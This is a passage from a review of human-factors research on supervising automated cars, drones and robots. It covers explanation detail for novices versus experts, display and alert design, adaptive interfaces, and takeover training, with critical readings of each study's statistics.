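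The same controllers could not understand why an agent kept directing another aircraft when they would have returned it to its own navigation. They also found Falcon's plans a lot to interpret. They could use their expertise to recognise a poor decision, but not to work out why the software had made it. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and their study had no novice group. Still, their examples count against the idea that experts have little use for explanations.

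Cartocci and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to vary both the user's expertise and the explanation given. They tested 11 experts, mostly instructors with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and 10 students near the end of air traffic controller training. Software suggested how to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only the suggested routes and instructions, while another added a coloured map of the safe and unsafe alternatives the software had considered.

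Regardless of expertise, participants were more willing to use the software with the map, and their brain recordings indicated a lower workload. The added information therefore seems to have reduced effort for experts as well as students, contrary to the argument that extra detail burdens people who already know the job. Students expected the software to have a greater effect on their work than experts did.

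The experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between the groups. Even if every participant used both displays, groups of 11 and 10 were large enough to reliably detect a difference in gains only if it was about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The experts were also 19 years older on average. The students had nearly finished their training, so the study compared people who could all do the task. Being willing to use software also doesn't show that people make better decisions with it.

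The groups also differed in their experience with air traffic control, but not with the software. After a year of using the software, both groups might find the map redundant. No study here varied domain experience, system experience and explanation together, so the best evidence for adapting explanations to system experience still comes from classroom studies.

### Detail at the right moment

The same person can need different amounts of detail at different times. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that lets controllers replay each conflict between aircraft and see which strategy the software chose. Its designers intend it for training and review after an exercise, and say that this much detail would be an unnecessary burden in routine work. An expert reviewing a near miss may therefore want more explanation than a novice doing routine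 work.

Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research with similar findings. Controllers found explanations most valuable when they disagreed with the software or had to document a decision, and often unnecessary when its advice matched what they expected. But withholding an explanation because a controller agrees with the software is risky, since both can make the same mistake.

Another option is to let operators ask for explanations. Atakishiyev and colleagues call answers to users' questions "inquisitive" explanations, and consider them less well studied than messages that a car gives unprompted. Experts could then skip what they already know. Novices may not know what to ask, and an urgent takeover leaves no time for questions, so a system would still have to show or say the facts that matter immediately without being asked.

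A company could combine these ideas without labelling anyone a novice or an expert. The drone would always report that it had detected mist. The first several times an operator saw it descend, it would also explain that it does this without waiting for approval. It would give that explanation again after any software update that changed the behaviour.

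## Displays and alerts for different levels of experience

A drone that stops explaining its descent once an operator has seen it several times is adapting its display to that person. Designers first have to make more basic choices, such as which readings stay on the screen, what sets off an alert, and whether the alert is a light, a sound or a vibration. Most studies of these choices tested only one kind of operator, so there is fair evidence that some designs work, but much less that they work better for novices than for experts.

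### What stays on the screen

Many control stations split information across separate camera feeds, panels of readings and flat maps. The operator has to combine these views mentally, and often rotate them. For instance, when a drone is flying south on a map with north at the top, a turn to its left appears as a move to the right. *FleetScape* (2026) proposes a mixed-reality table showing a whole drone fleet as a solution to this problem. Experienced operators have practised combining and rotating separate views, so a single shared picture should help novices more.

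The layout of readings on a screen can matter a great deal, even to experts. In the 2016 military research *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, five reserve operators with four to seven years' experience monitored the engines, radio links and other systems of simulated aircraft. At first they opened one aircraft's form at a time and compared 13 numbers with a paper checklist. The researchers then improved the screen in stages.

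| Screen | Aircraft per operator | Time to notice a fault | Time to notice an aircraft off its route | Time to find a fault's cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and a paper checklist | 5 | Mostly late | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coloured warnings, all aircraft visible at once | 5, then 10 | 5 seconds | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| One icon per aircraft on the map, plus a route alert | 15 to 17 | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 13 minutes |
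| Trend graphs for each reading | Up to 10 | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Usually under 5 minutes |

The researchers conclude that one experienced operator can supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently, but only if the operator's sole task is to monitor the aircraft's health. When ten operators each had to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline with three aircraft, seven gave up before the end. With four aircraft, some operators ignored one of the video feeds.

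Even the figure of 15 aircraft depends on accurate warnings. Checking one aircraft still took about two minutes with the coloured warnings, so checking all 15 would take half an hour. Operators who noticed faults within five seconds must therefore have been responding to the warnings. A fault that triggered no warning could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The same five people used every screen in the same order, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it. The time to notice an aircraft off its route fell from three minutes to five seconds when the route alert was introduced. No novices took part, but they might gain even more from coloured warnings, which remove the need to know the normal values. They might gain less from a trend graph, which helps only people who know what a falling pressure means.

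NASA researchers are more cautious about increasing the number of aircraft. Aerospace America reports that operators who saw mock-ups of a screen for ten aircraft worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. These operators were considering the whole job of supervising a flight, including emergencies, so this does not contradict the military result.

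A measure called fan-out gives a rough idea of how experience affects these limits. It divides the time a drone can work usefully after an instruction by the time the operator needs to give one. If a drone works for ten minutes after each instruction, a novice who needs two minutes to instruct it can manage five drones, and an expert who needs one minute can manage ten. The calculation assumes that two drones never need attention at once. A clearer display could bring the novice closer to the expert's figure.

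### What triggers an alert

Alerts can add to the clutter on a display. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang list "misplaced salience", where colours and alarms draw attention to the wrong thing, among the main design faults in systems for supervising several drones. They also list attentional tunnelling, in which an operator fixates on one item and misses others.

An alert can also discourage people from acting. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people monitor video from three, five, seven or nine automated cars around Coventry. Participants had to spot any car that was stuck and assign it to another operator. Each video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the car had been stationary, and a short text explaining why it had stopped. After ten seconds the border turned amber to signal that the car had stopped, probably temporarily.

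In each session, the researchers left out the amber alert for the last stop of one car. Without it, people intervened more often, both when the car needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The alert therefore prevented unnecessary interventions but also some useful ones.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a human urge to act and to resolve unfinished business, which the amber border calmed by suggesting that the car was aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is that participants had learned that green meant the car was not stopped, and that amber should follow after ten seconds. If the border stayed green while the car stood still for much longer, the car would look faulty, so intervening was reasonable. The experiment shows how people respond when an expected alert fails to appear, which may differ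 from how they respond if they have never had one. An operator who had used the display for a year would notice the missing amber, but someone on their first day might not.

The urge to act is also hard to separate from good judgement. People were more likely to intervene the longer a car had been stationary (r = 0.83). But stops designed to prompt an intervention lasted 51 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for harmless ones, so a long stop suggested that intervention was needed.

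Over half the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants suggested a camera inside the car or updates on the passengers' progress. Either would probably help novices most, because experienced staff would know how long boarding can take. A message that a stop is probably temporary may also help novices most, since the novices in the CSIRO tunnels tended to treat any stop as a failure. Bogg and Birrell did not compare people by experience, so neither idea has evidence from both novices and experienced staff.

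One recommendation for designers is to confirm when the car is performing as expected and to give no message when it is unsure. Giving no message is risky because silence can also mean that the radio link has failed or that the software has not noticed a problem. Students in Skitka's study missed many events that their automated aid did not announce. A separate signal for "unsure" would avoid this ambiguity.

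### Which sense carries it

Supervisors do almost all of their work by sight, so an alert that uses another sense should interfere less with their other tasks. Williams's drone experiment gave some support for this, because pilots and non-pilots both responded sooner to an engine failure they could hear.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested vibration as a way to show supervisors where hazards are. Eighteen students and research staff wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors while they supervised a simulated car or drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on it from different directions, and the vest vibrated at a point that showed each one's direction. For the drone, a vibration on the upper chest meant a hazard above, and one on the abdomen meant a hazard below. Each person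 used the screens alone, the vest with the screens off, and both together.

| Display | Self-rated awareness, car | Self-rated awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

(The paper's text gives 23.7 for the car with both displays, but the component scores add up to about 25.4, so the figure in its table is the right one.)

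Participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, alone or combined with the screens, and reported no significant increase in workload. The study could have missed a moderate increase, though average workload barely changed. Participants had lower awareness and a higher workload when supervising the drone than when supervising the car.

Surprisingly, people felt more aware with the screens off than with four camera views. The task explains much of this. They had to report how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, and the vest gave them exactly that information, though it could not indicate whether an approaching object was a bus or a bird. The drone's cameras also had no side views, which put the screens at a disadvantage.

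Wang and colleagues measured awareness only with SART ratings, although participants also reported the hazards aloud after each trial. Checking those reports against the simulation would be a much better test of awareness. The vest received perfect information in the study, but on a real vehicle it could vibrate only for hazards that the sensors had detected. An operator who came to rely on it might stop looking for hazards the sensors had missed.

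Nobody compared novices with experts on the vest. Participants needed eight to ten minutes to learn the patterns, and moving patterns had confused people in pilot tests with several hazards, so users need some experience with the vest itself. An expert who already scans the cameras well might gain little from it, except when they have to look at something else.

That exception matters for takeovers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which vibration worked better than visual signals for takeover requests when drivers were doing a visually demanding task. But they also cite an experiment in which seat vibrations involved a trade-off between reacting quickly and steering steadily. Novices already steer less steadily after a takeover, so a signal that makes them react sooner could worsen the manoeuvre.

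### Marking hazards on the picture

Augmented reality can mark a hazard directly in the operator's view. In *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience* (Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner, 2024), 37 people acted as remote shuttle drivers and watched 15 short videos of real streets. Some videos had a box around a possible hazard, and some had a box and a warning sign.

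The boxes made the task feel easier, lowering its average difficulty rating from 2.7 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. The warning sign did not lower the rating further. People also identified more hazards with the boxes. The improvement was clearest for indirect clues, such as a child's toy car lying between two parked cars.

Six participants found boxes around these clues misleading, and seven did not regard an unattended pram or bicycle as a hazard, although a child could have appeared from behind it. A box helps people perceive an object, but they still need to know that a toy may mean a child is nearby. An inexperienced driver could therefore notice the object without predicting the danger, while a box might be enough for an experienced driver. The participants' driving experience varied widely, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not report whether the boxes helped some more than others.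 A label such as "child may follow" would tell novices what to expect, but it would also give everyone else a few more words to read.

### Whether the machine asks for help

An operator who receives an alert must still decide what to do, but a request for help at least makes clear when to intervene. In Bogg and Birrell's study, participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because most stops needed no intervention.

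Requests should help novices who are poor at judging when to step in, and most people in the CSIRO study preferred them. However, each request interrupts the operator's other work. In the earlier example of the robot beside the rock, an unnecessary intervention wastes 20 seconds and waiting in vain wastes 60. If p is again the chance that the robot frees itself, and each interruption takes c seconds, a request is worthwhile when 20p + c is less than 60(1 − p), or when p is below (60 − c)/80.

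| Time lost from other work | Ask for help if the chance of recovery is below |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 75% |
| 20 seconds | 50% |
| 40 seconds | 25% |

A robot should therefore make fewer requests when its operator is busy. This complicates Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that interfaces should prompt novices more and interrupt experts less. A novice gains more from a well-timed request but probably takes longer to answer it and return to other work. No study here gave novices and experts different rates of request and compared the results, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

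An overconfident robot would also fail to ask for help when it was stuck, and a novice who had learned to wait for requests would keep waiting. An expert who still watched the robot could catch the problem, so it is not safe to remove the ordinary display just because the robot can ask for help.

### Showing the limits directly

Most displays show readings and leave the operator to work out which actions are possible. Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed around 1990 for industrial plants, shows the physical limits on those actions in the display. Operators can then see whether an action is possible instead of calculating it, and they still have the underlying readings when something unfamiliar happens.

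The drone in the headwind shows how this would work. It is 3 km from home and 3 km from its last waypoint, with 40 per cent of its battery left. Flying out against the wind uses 7 per cent per kilometre, and flying home with it uses 3.5. If the drone flies another x kilometres before turning back, it needs 7x + 3.5(x + 3) per cent, which reaches 40 when x is about 2.8. An ecological display would draw a line on the map 2.8 km ahead, just short of the waypoint, so a novice could see at a glance that the drone must skip it.

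The line is accurate only if the calculation behind it is correct. If a damaged propeller, not the wind, were causing the extra consumption, the drone would use 7 per cent per kilometre in both directions and would have to turn back after only 1.4 km. A novice would have no reason to doubt the line at 2.8 km, but an expert might if the display also showed that the calculation was based on a headwind. Showing this assumption takes little space and gives both of them something to check.

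The best-known trial of novices gaining skill with such a display used a simulated heating and pumping plant rather than a vehicle. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) had beginners run the plant almost daily for about six months. One group saw a conventional diagram of the equipment, and the other also saw the flows of mass and energy through it. The groups' average speeds were similar, but even after months of practice, people with the conventional diagram occasionally took about twice as long as usual. Only a few people took part, but the result suggests that this kind of display can keep helping people after they become skilled, unlike the step-by-step guidance behind the expertise reversal effect.

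For remote driving, the 2016 military team gave operators of ground vehicles markers for the vehicle's width and a line for its predicted path, to show whether it would fit through a gap. In an initial check, operators drove faster and more accurately, but they were experienced, so the check did not show whether the display helps novices. The closest comparison of the two groups is the air traffic control study by Cartocci and colleagues, in which both students and experts liked a map of safe and unsafe options.

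### Displays that adapt to the operator

An adaptive interface estimates how skilled the operator is, chooses a level of help to match, and revises both as it collects more evidence. Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar (2013) describe an early example in *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences*. Their operators controlled several robots that had to carry an object together without dropping it, and the system adjusted how much the robots did by themselves.

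The system inferred skill from behaviour such as how long a task took and how often the operator sent commands. It then grouped operators using k-means clustering, which places each person in the group whose average measurements are closest to theirs. The robots did more by themselves where the operator was weak. According to Jiang and colleagues, the system did not allow for people improving over time, so it lacked the updating step.

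Sorting operators into novices and experts can also go wrong. Suppose experts average 60 seconds per task and 12 commands a minute, and novices average 120 seconds and 24 commands. A careful expert takes 105 seconds and sends 14 commands a minute. On the raw numbers, this person is much closer to the novices because the difference in seconds outweighs the difference in commands. If the designer rescales the two measures to count equally, the same person is closer to the experts. The help operators get therefore depends on a scaling choice they never see.

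In *Modeling User Expertise for Choosing Levels of Shared Autonomy*, Milliken and Hollinger tested a system that updates its estimate of a person's expertise. Fourteen people used a keyboard to drive a simulated robot through 30 maps with obstacles. The system first treated each person as equally likely to be a beginner or an expert. After each map, it revised this estimate based on the number of collisions, the difficulty of the map and the help the person had received, then chose one of four levels of help for the next map. With more help, the robot slowed down and steered away from obstacles more strongly. The system has to account for this help because otherwise it could mistake a beginner for an expert when the robot prevents collisions.

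The system could mistake a lucky beginner for an expert. Suppose experts finish a map without a collision 60 per cent of the time and beginners 20 per cent, so that a clean map is three times as likely from an expert. One beginner in 25 would finish the first two maps cleanly, raising the estimated probability that they are an expert from 50 per cent to 75 and then 90, and the robot would withdraw most of its help. The beginner would then start hitting things. If a map with a collision is four times as likely from a beginner, the first one lowers the estimate only to 69 per cent and the second to 36. The system therefore needs two bad maps to correct itself, which is harmless in a simulator but could mean two crashes on a road.

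The opposite mistake does less harm. After the training maps, all participants drove each of five more maps twice, once with the least help and once with the most.

| Effect of the most help, over five maps | 4 beginners | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Extra time to finish | 7.5 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Extra time pressing keys | 16.6 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

When it is unclear whether a user is a beginner or an expert, the system should give more help, because treating an expert as a beginner adds about eight seconds of driving, while the opposite mistake leads to three or four collisions.

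Milliken and Hollinger directly tested whether beginners and experts benefited differently, which few studies do, and report that beginners gained significantly more (p = 0.037). But their test assumed that results varied equally within each group, and the beginners' results varied twice as much as the experts'. A test without that assumption gives a p-value of about 0.17. The "experts" were also people who had hit few obstacles in training, so they had fewer collisions left to avoid.

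Users in pilot tests became frustrated when the robot changed its level of help without notice. They kept driving as if it would behave as before, and made mistakes until they realised it had changed. The researchers solved this by displaying the current level of help on the screen. This is a serious problem for adaptive systems in general, because a machine that keeps changing is harder to learn.

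### Letting operators adjust the display

If operators choose their own settings, changes never surprise them. But they have to find time to make the changes, and novices may not know which settings they need. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment in which pilots could switch between four levels of automation during a mission with several drones. The approach looked promising, and the pilots wanted more flexibility, such as different levels within a single task.

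*Know Thy User* (Lewis and Sukthankar, 2014) makes the most direct comparison. It tested an adaptive interface, in which the robots took on more of the work when necessary, against a configurable one, in which users created new commands by demonstrating them. Which worked better depended mainly on the user's expertise. This is some of the best evidence that one design may not suit everyone, but the study used robots with arms, and it counted users as experts if they passed two out of three tests of navigation, handling objects and coordinating robots, so an expert could still be poor at one of these.

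Operators who share work need important information and controls to be in the same place on their displays. Remote assistants in a pool may have to hand a difficult incident to a colleague, who will lose time if the battery reading or the stop button is somewhere else. A company could fix the position of anything needed in an emergency and let operators rearrange the rest.

In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) track an operator's eyes while they watch videos of two robots, then replay moments when their gaze jumped from one view to another. The operator explains why they looked away. An AI model uses the explanations to draft a profile of what attracts the operator's attention, and the operator reviews the draft. A designer could then change the robots' behaviour so that a robot doing routine work does not distract the operator from one doing something dangerous.

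People's gaze patterns varied, which supports the case for individual profiles. But the evaluation tested the profiling tool, not whether it helped anyone supervise robots better. The tool also creates each profile only once, before the operator starts working with the fleet, so a new recruit's profile would still describe a novice after they gained experience, unless someone repeated the process.

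## Training and qualifying supervisors

A profile made on a recruit's first day can show a designer what the recruit notices, but the recruit still has to learn what to watch for. Training has to cover the automation's limits, such as its tendency to follow painted lines into roadworks. It also has to cover what recruits are responsible for while the automation is working, where to look, and how to take over or step in. An instructor can explain a takeover or let recruits practise it.

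### Does practice add to instruction?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tested instruction with and without practice. They recruited 48 drivers aged 18 to 30 who had held a licence for no more than a year, had driven less than 5,000 km in the past year and had never used driver assistance. Everyone had an introduction and a short drive with one takeover. The researchers then randomly assigned 16 drivers to each kind of training:

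- The basic group learned only how to use the system.
- The instruction group also discussed real crashes. They learned what a Level 3 car cannot do, how a demanding task slows a takeover, and what their legal responsibilities were.
- The practice group received the same instruction and then learned a routine. They had to leave the other task, scan the road and mirrors, switch off the automation, and choose a manoeuvre. They rehearsed this four times, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each attempt.

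Each driver then took over four times in a simulator, at roadworks or a fog bank, with 6 or 10 seconds' warning. Until each takeover request, they did arithmetic or a memory task on a screen beside the wheel.

| Measure | Instruction group, compared with basic | Practice group, compared with basic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the other task before the request | 15 points lower | 23 points lower |
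| Share of time looking at the road ahead before the request | 11 points higher | 13 points higher |
| Glances of over two seconds at the other task | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time to switch off the automation | 0.85 seconds shorter | 0.82 seconds shorter |
| Average distance from the centre of the lane | No significant difference | 11 cm less |
| Self-rated workload, out of 20 | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |
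| Trust in the automation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Instruction alone produced the full gain in takeover speed. Practice made takeovers feel easier, and drivers who had practised looked at the other task less often than the other two groups did.

The trained drivers spent much more time looking at the road before the takeover request came, which would be enough to explain their faster response. They may not have learned to recover from distraction more quickly. Watching the road also meant giving up some of the freedom to do other things that a Level 3 car offers. That is probably safer, but someone who bought the car to answer email while it drives may not keep it up.

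The evidence that practice improved steering is weak. Wang and colleagues corrected most of their tests for comparing several groups, but seem not to have corrected the one for lane position, where correction would raise the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.06. They also seem not to have corrected the test showing that heart rates rose less in the practice group, where the p-value would rise from 0.04 to about 0.09. They also conclude that the practice group kept closer to the lane centre than the instruction group, but that difference was not significant.

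The findings on where drivers looked also call for caution. The practice group looked at the mirrors significantly more than the others, but the difference was less than one percentage point of their time. The figures for how widely drivers scanned are inconsistent. The practice group exceeded the instruction group by 0.21, and the instruction group exceeded the basic group by 0.19, so the practice group should have exceeded the basic group by 0.40, but the paper gives 0.10.

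Wang and colleagues found no change in trust, so they suggest that training worked by improving skill. But with 16 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so trust may have fallen somewhat.

The practice group also rehearsed in the same simulator shortly before the test, and the researchers did not retest anyone later. The study is good evidence that training can change what new drivers do on the same day, but it does not show how they would drive a month later.

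### A checklist for experienced drivers

Experienced drivers may need a takeover routine too, since manual driving never requires one. The University of Nottingham (2020) reported a simulator trial of a checklist called CHAT, short for "check, assess, takeover". The drivers, all experienced, spent 15 minutes training themselves to use a Level 3 car. One group watched a narrated presentation that taught the checklist, and the other read a document based on a car's operating manual.

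| After a request to take over | Checklist group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first glance at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time spent still glancing at the other activity | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 90% | 24% |

(The university's announcement describes the manual group as taking almost ten times longer to give driving their full attention, but 11.2 seconds is about six times 1.8.)

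These differences are very large for 15 minutes of training. The takeovers were planned, and drivers had plenty of warning. In most of the experiments described earlier, a driver who took 21 seconds to look up would already have crashed. A checklist is better suited to a planned takeover than to an emergency.

The comparison also favoured the checklist group. The manual group read a document from the manual of a Level 2 car, written for a driver who must watch the road all the time. The checklist group also received a professional actor's narration and material on their new role, so the trial cannot show how much the checklist itself contributed. The researchers acknowledge that the training probably motivated drivers to behave in a particular way, and that a checklist does not replace knowledge and practice. Even so, three-quarters of the experienced drivers in the manual group missed a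 car close behind them, so years of driving may not prepare someone for a takeover.

Training also has to reach drivers, and Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation, which paid for the trial, doubted that many of them read the manual. One alternative is to teach them in the car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) studied whether drivers would voluntarily take part in training while using a Level 2 system. The lessons began only at places the researchers considered safe, such as a straight road with no merging traffic, and a commercial version would need the same safeguard. The study did not examine whether the lessons improved driving.

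### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Most driver training for automation explains what the system cannot do. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared this with training that focuses on the driver's responsibility. Participants used Level 2 automation in a simulator that also reminded them to watch the road. One group learned about the system's limits, another about the driver's role, and a third had no training.

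When the road gave no advance clue of trouble, the responsibility group took fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at another task than either of the other groups. The responsibility group also took over sooner than the group that had learned about limits. Surprisingly, the untrained group did too, so learning about the limits seems to have slowed drivers down.

One possible reason is that a list of limits gives drivers something to check. They may see a stopped van and wonder whether stopped vans were on the list, while a driver who feels responsible brakes without checking. But some events in the experiment needed no action, so a faster takeover was not always better.

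DeGuzman and Donmez also found that responsibility training had extra benefits in the kinds of events it had covered. For example, drivers who had the training spent more time looking at clues that something was about to happen. People may not apply what they learned in one situation to another, so a course should include many different situations. In an earlier thesis on the same work, DeGuzman (2023) calls the support for this approach preliminary.

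These results fit those of Wang and colleagues, who also credit the lessons on responsibility for faster reactions. But their instruction group learned about limits and responsibility together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Training should continue to cover the system's limits. A driver who feels responsible will watch the road, but won't know to expect trouble at faded lane markings without learning that the system may struggle there. Remote assistants need this knowledge even more, because they must judge whether a particular plan is sound. Training probably works best if it teaches responsibility first and then ties each limit to an action, such as "if the lane markings disappear, take the wheel".

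### Practising with automation that fails

A simulator can show a driver several serious mistakes by the car in one afternoon, whereas the owner of a reliable car may drive for ten years without seeing one.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this idea in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnoses against other readings. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, though still not always enough. This suggests that experiencing a failure reduces complacency, but the experiment was small and did not involve vehicles.

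Roberts, Hanson and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to Level 2 driving in *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program*. As its name indicates, the programme uses the trainee's mistakes as the starting point for coaching and then for mastering the task.

Trainees need practice with silent failures, because explaining automation errors to Skitka's students did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce. An instructor could stage the earlier example of the drone whose satellite position drifts without a warning.

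Practice failures should also be rare and varied. If the automation fails on every practice flight, trainees will expect a failure and watch more closely than they would at work. If it always fails in the same way, they will learn to look for that one fault. An instructor could stage two different failures somewhere in twenty flights and discuss each one afterwards, including with trainees who missed it.

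### Do supervisors need to steer by hand?

Armed forces have traditionally taught drone operators to fly before teaching them to supervise. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now studies autonomous vehicles, has long questioned this. Cummings (2010) pointed out that the US Army could train drone operators in about ten weeks, while the Air Force required two years of pilot training for what she described as the same aircraft. Army operators used point-and-click commands, while Air Force pilots used a joystick.

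Cummings attributed roughly half of all Predator drone accidents to pilot error, and argued that flying by joystick over a delayed link added risk. Pilot training may still have reduced accidents, since the figure is a share of accidents rather than an accident rate, and the joystick and the delay could cause even well-trained pilots to make errors.

There is also a theoretical case for teaching manual skill. In a talk published by the National Academies, Cummings described expertise as developing from basic skills to rules, then knowledge, then expert judgement. Mastering the basics frees a person's attention for the next stage. If so, someone who can fly by hand might have more attention left for supervising. But if the automation does the basic work, the operator may be able to start at a later stage.

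Cummings's group at Duke University tested this with a small drone. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a plan for 36 participants in three groups.

| Group | Training | Controls in the test | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | Joysticks | $40 |
| 2 | Manual and supervisory | Waypoints on a map | $50 |
| 3 | Supervisory only | Waypoints on a map | $25 |

In the test, participants had to fly through a mock-up of a damaged nuclear plant, read a control panel and return. After they read the panel, they heard an explosion and the way back changed, so they needed to find another route. The researchers expected people with both kinds of training to handle this emergency best.

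*The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy* (Kim, 2018) reports that people trained in both methods did unexpectedly poorly, and suggests that extra training can damage existing skills. In *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) analysed the order in which people used the controls, using a hidden Markov model, which infers a person's unseen strategy from a sequence of actions. People trained in both methods were less able to choose the right action at the right time than people trained only to supervise.

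The group trained only to supervise did better with less preparation. According to the plan, they skipped the lessons on navigation and emergencies. Learning two sets of controls may have confused the group trained in both methods, so that they tried to fly the drone by waypoints as if they still had joysticks. They may also have been tired from the longer training. Duke based payments on training time and paid them twice as much as those trained only to supervise.

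With about 12 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. Zhou and colleagues found that participants completed the task more often with supervisory controls than with manual ones, but the difference was not significant. Their finding about timing describes participants' behavior rather than mission performance. Participants had only a short course in flying by hand, so the results provide little evidence about pilots with years of practice.

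The experiment's most important limit is that the emergency changed the building but left the drone's automation working. Nobody supervising had to fly by hand, so the experiment cannot test the main argument for manual skill, which is that the operator may need it when the automation stops.

In another experiment from Cummings's group, people searched drone images for targets, in some cases with software that suggested a target and was occasionally wrong (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019, *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements*). Training in the basic skill did not make the search faster. Among novices who used the software, those with this training misidentified more targets, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators made significantly fewer mistakes when the software was wrong. A short course in the basic skill may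 therefore be no substitute for experience, and might make novices overconfident.

Whether to teach manual control should depend on whether the operator will ever use it. Level 3 drivers and airline pilots may suddenly have to take the controls, so manual skill is valuable to them. Aurora's remote assistants have no way to steer a truck, so practice at steering one would teach them little that they need.

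Tesla's remote operators and a few Waymo staff fall in between, because they can move a car themselves in rare cases. They need repeated practice with the tools for this because they will almost never use them at work. The Duke results are a reason to teach the two methods separately and to show clearly on the screen which one is active.

### What working remote drivers say

Remote driving requires manual skill, but ordinary driving supplies only part of it. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers at five companies and interviewed four. The 16 had held driving licences for an average of 14.6 years. Eleven found remote driving more stressful than being a safety driver inside the vehicle, and none found it less stressful.

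The drivers disagreed about how long it took to adapt. Some said they were used to the video delay after one or two drives, while others said it took six to eight weeks or a couple of months. One interviewee needed six to eight weeks of training to feel completely comfortable, and another said the brain took up to six months to be "fully re-programmed". Hardin and colleagues conclude that drivers usually feel comfortable after six to eight weeks, but that figure is better read as a common answer than a standard. The drivers may also have meant different things by being used to the job.

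The trainees took longest to learn to judge depth and speed from a screen without feeling the car accelerate, which their years of driving had not prepared them to do.

The drivers considered daily practice essential, even for experts. They recommended practising evasive manoeuvres and testing reaction times with a safety driver in the car. They also wanted new staff to learn the local streets, agree on short phrases to use with the safety driver in an emergency, and prepare for stress. One driver described feeling "completely disempowered" when the network failed.

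Training was not standardized, and companies did not share their methods. Hardin and colleagues say that most training relied on drivers' own estimates of their ability. Those estimates are a poor basis for deciding who is ready. A company could instead measure how well a trainee holds a lane, brakes for a sudden obstacle and responds to a frozen picture, and repeat the tests until the results level off.

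All the participants in the study were remote drivers who had finished training and were still working. People who gave up or failed might have described a harder adjustment, and remote assistants may take a different amount of time to learn the job.

### What driving examiners would look for

The Dutch driving test authority wants to know how to examine people who use Level 3 cars. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with the think-aloud study mentioned earlier, in which eight of the authority's assessors took part. Each sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver in front imitated the automation.

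The assessors received 88 takeover requests over drives that averaged 73 minutes. They also took over 43 times without a request, often because the car was slow or had left a large gap that might annoy other drivers. Some experimenters let such situations develop more than others did, so the number of voluntary takeovers partly depends on who ran the session.

From the assessors' comments, Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that an examiner should check whether a candidate:

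- looks all around the car after a request, before steering or braking
- looks for the reason for the request
- takes over voluntarily when the car is disrupting traffic
- confirms after each handover whether the person or the car is driving

Assessors often mentioned searching for the reason behind a request. Several were puzzled by requests with no visible cause, and one wondered what they had done wrong. If the car gave its reason, this part of the test would be easier and the driver would have more time to look around.

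The researchers used an AI language model to group the comments into themes. They checked its quotations against the recordings and found similar themes with three other models, so the themes probably do not depend on the choice of model. The themes may depend more on the setting, because the assessors were thinking aloud for an experimenter, which would keep almost anyone alert, and they examine drivers for a living. One assessor attributed their watchfulness to professional habit, and another thought ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less.

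The criteria are therefore expert opinions about good driving. Nobody has shown that drivers who meet them have fewer crashes. Two of the criteria could cause problems. A full look around the car takes time that a driver with a six-second warning may not have, and taking over to keep traffic flowing adds handovers, each of which carries some risk.

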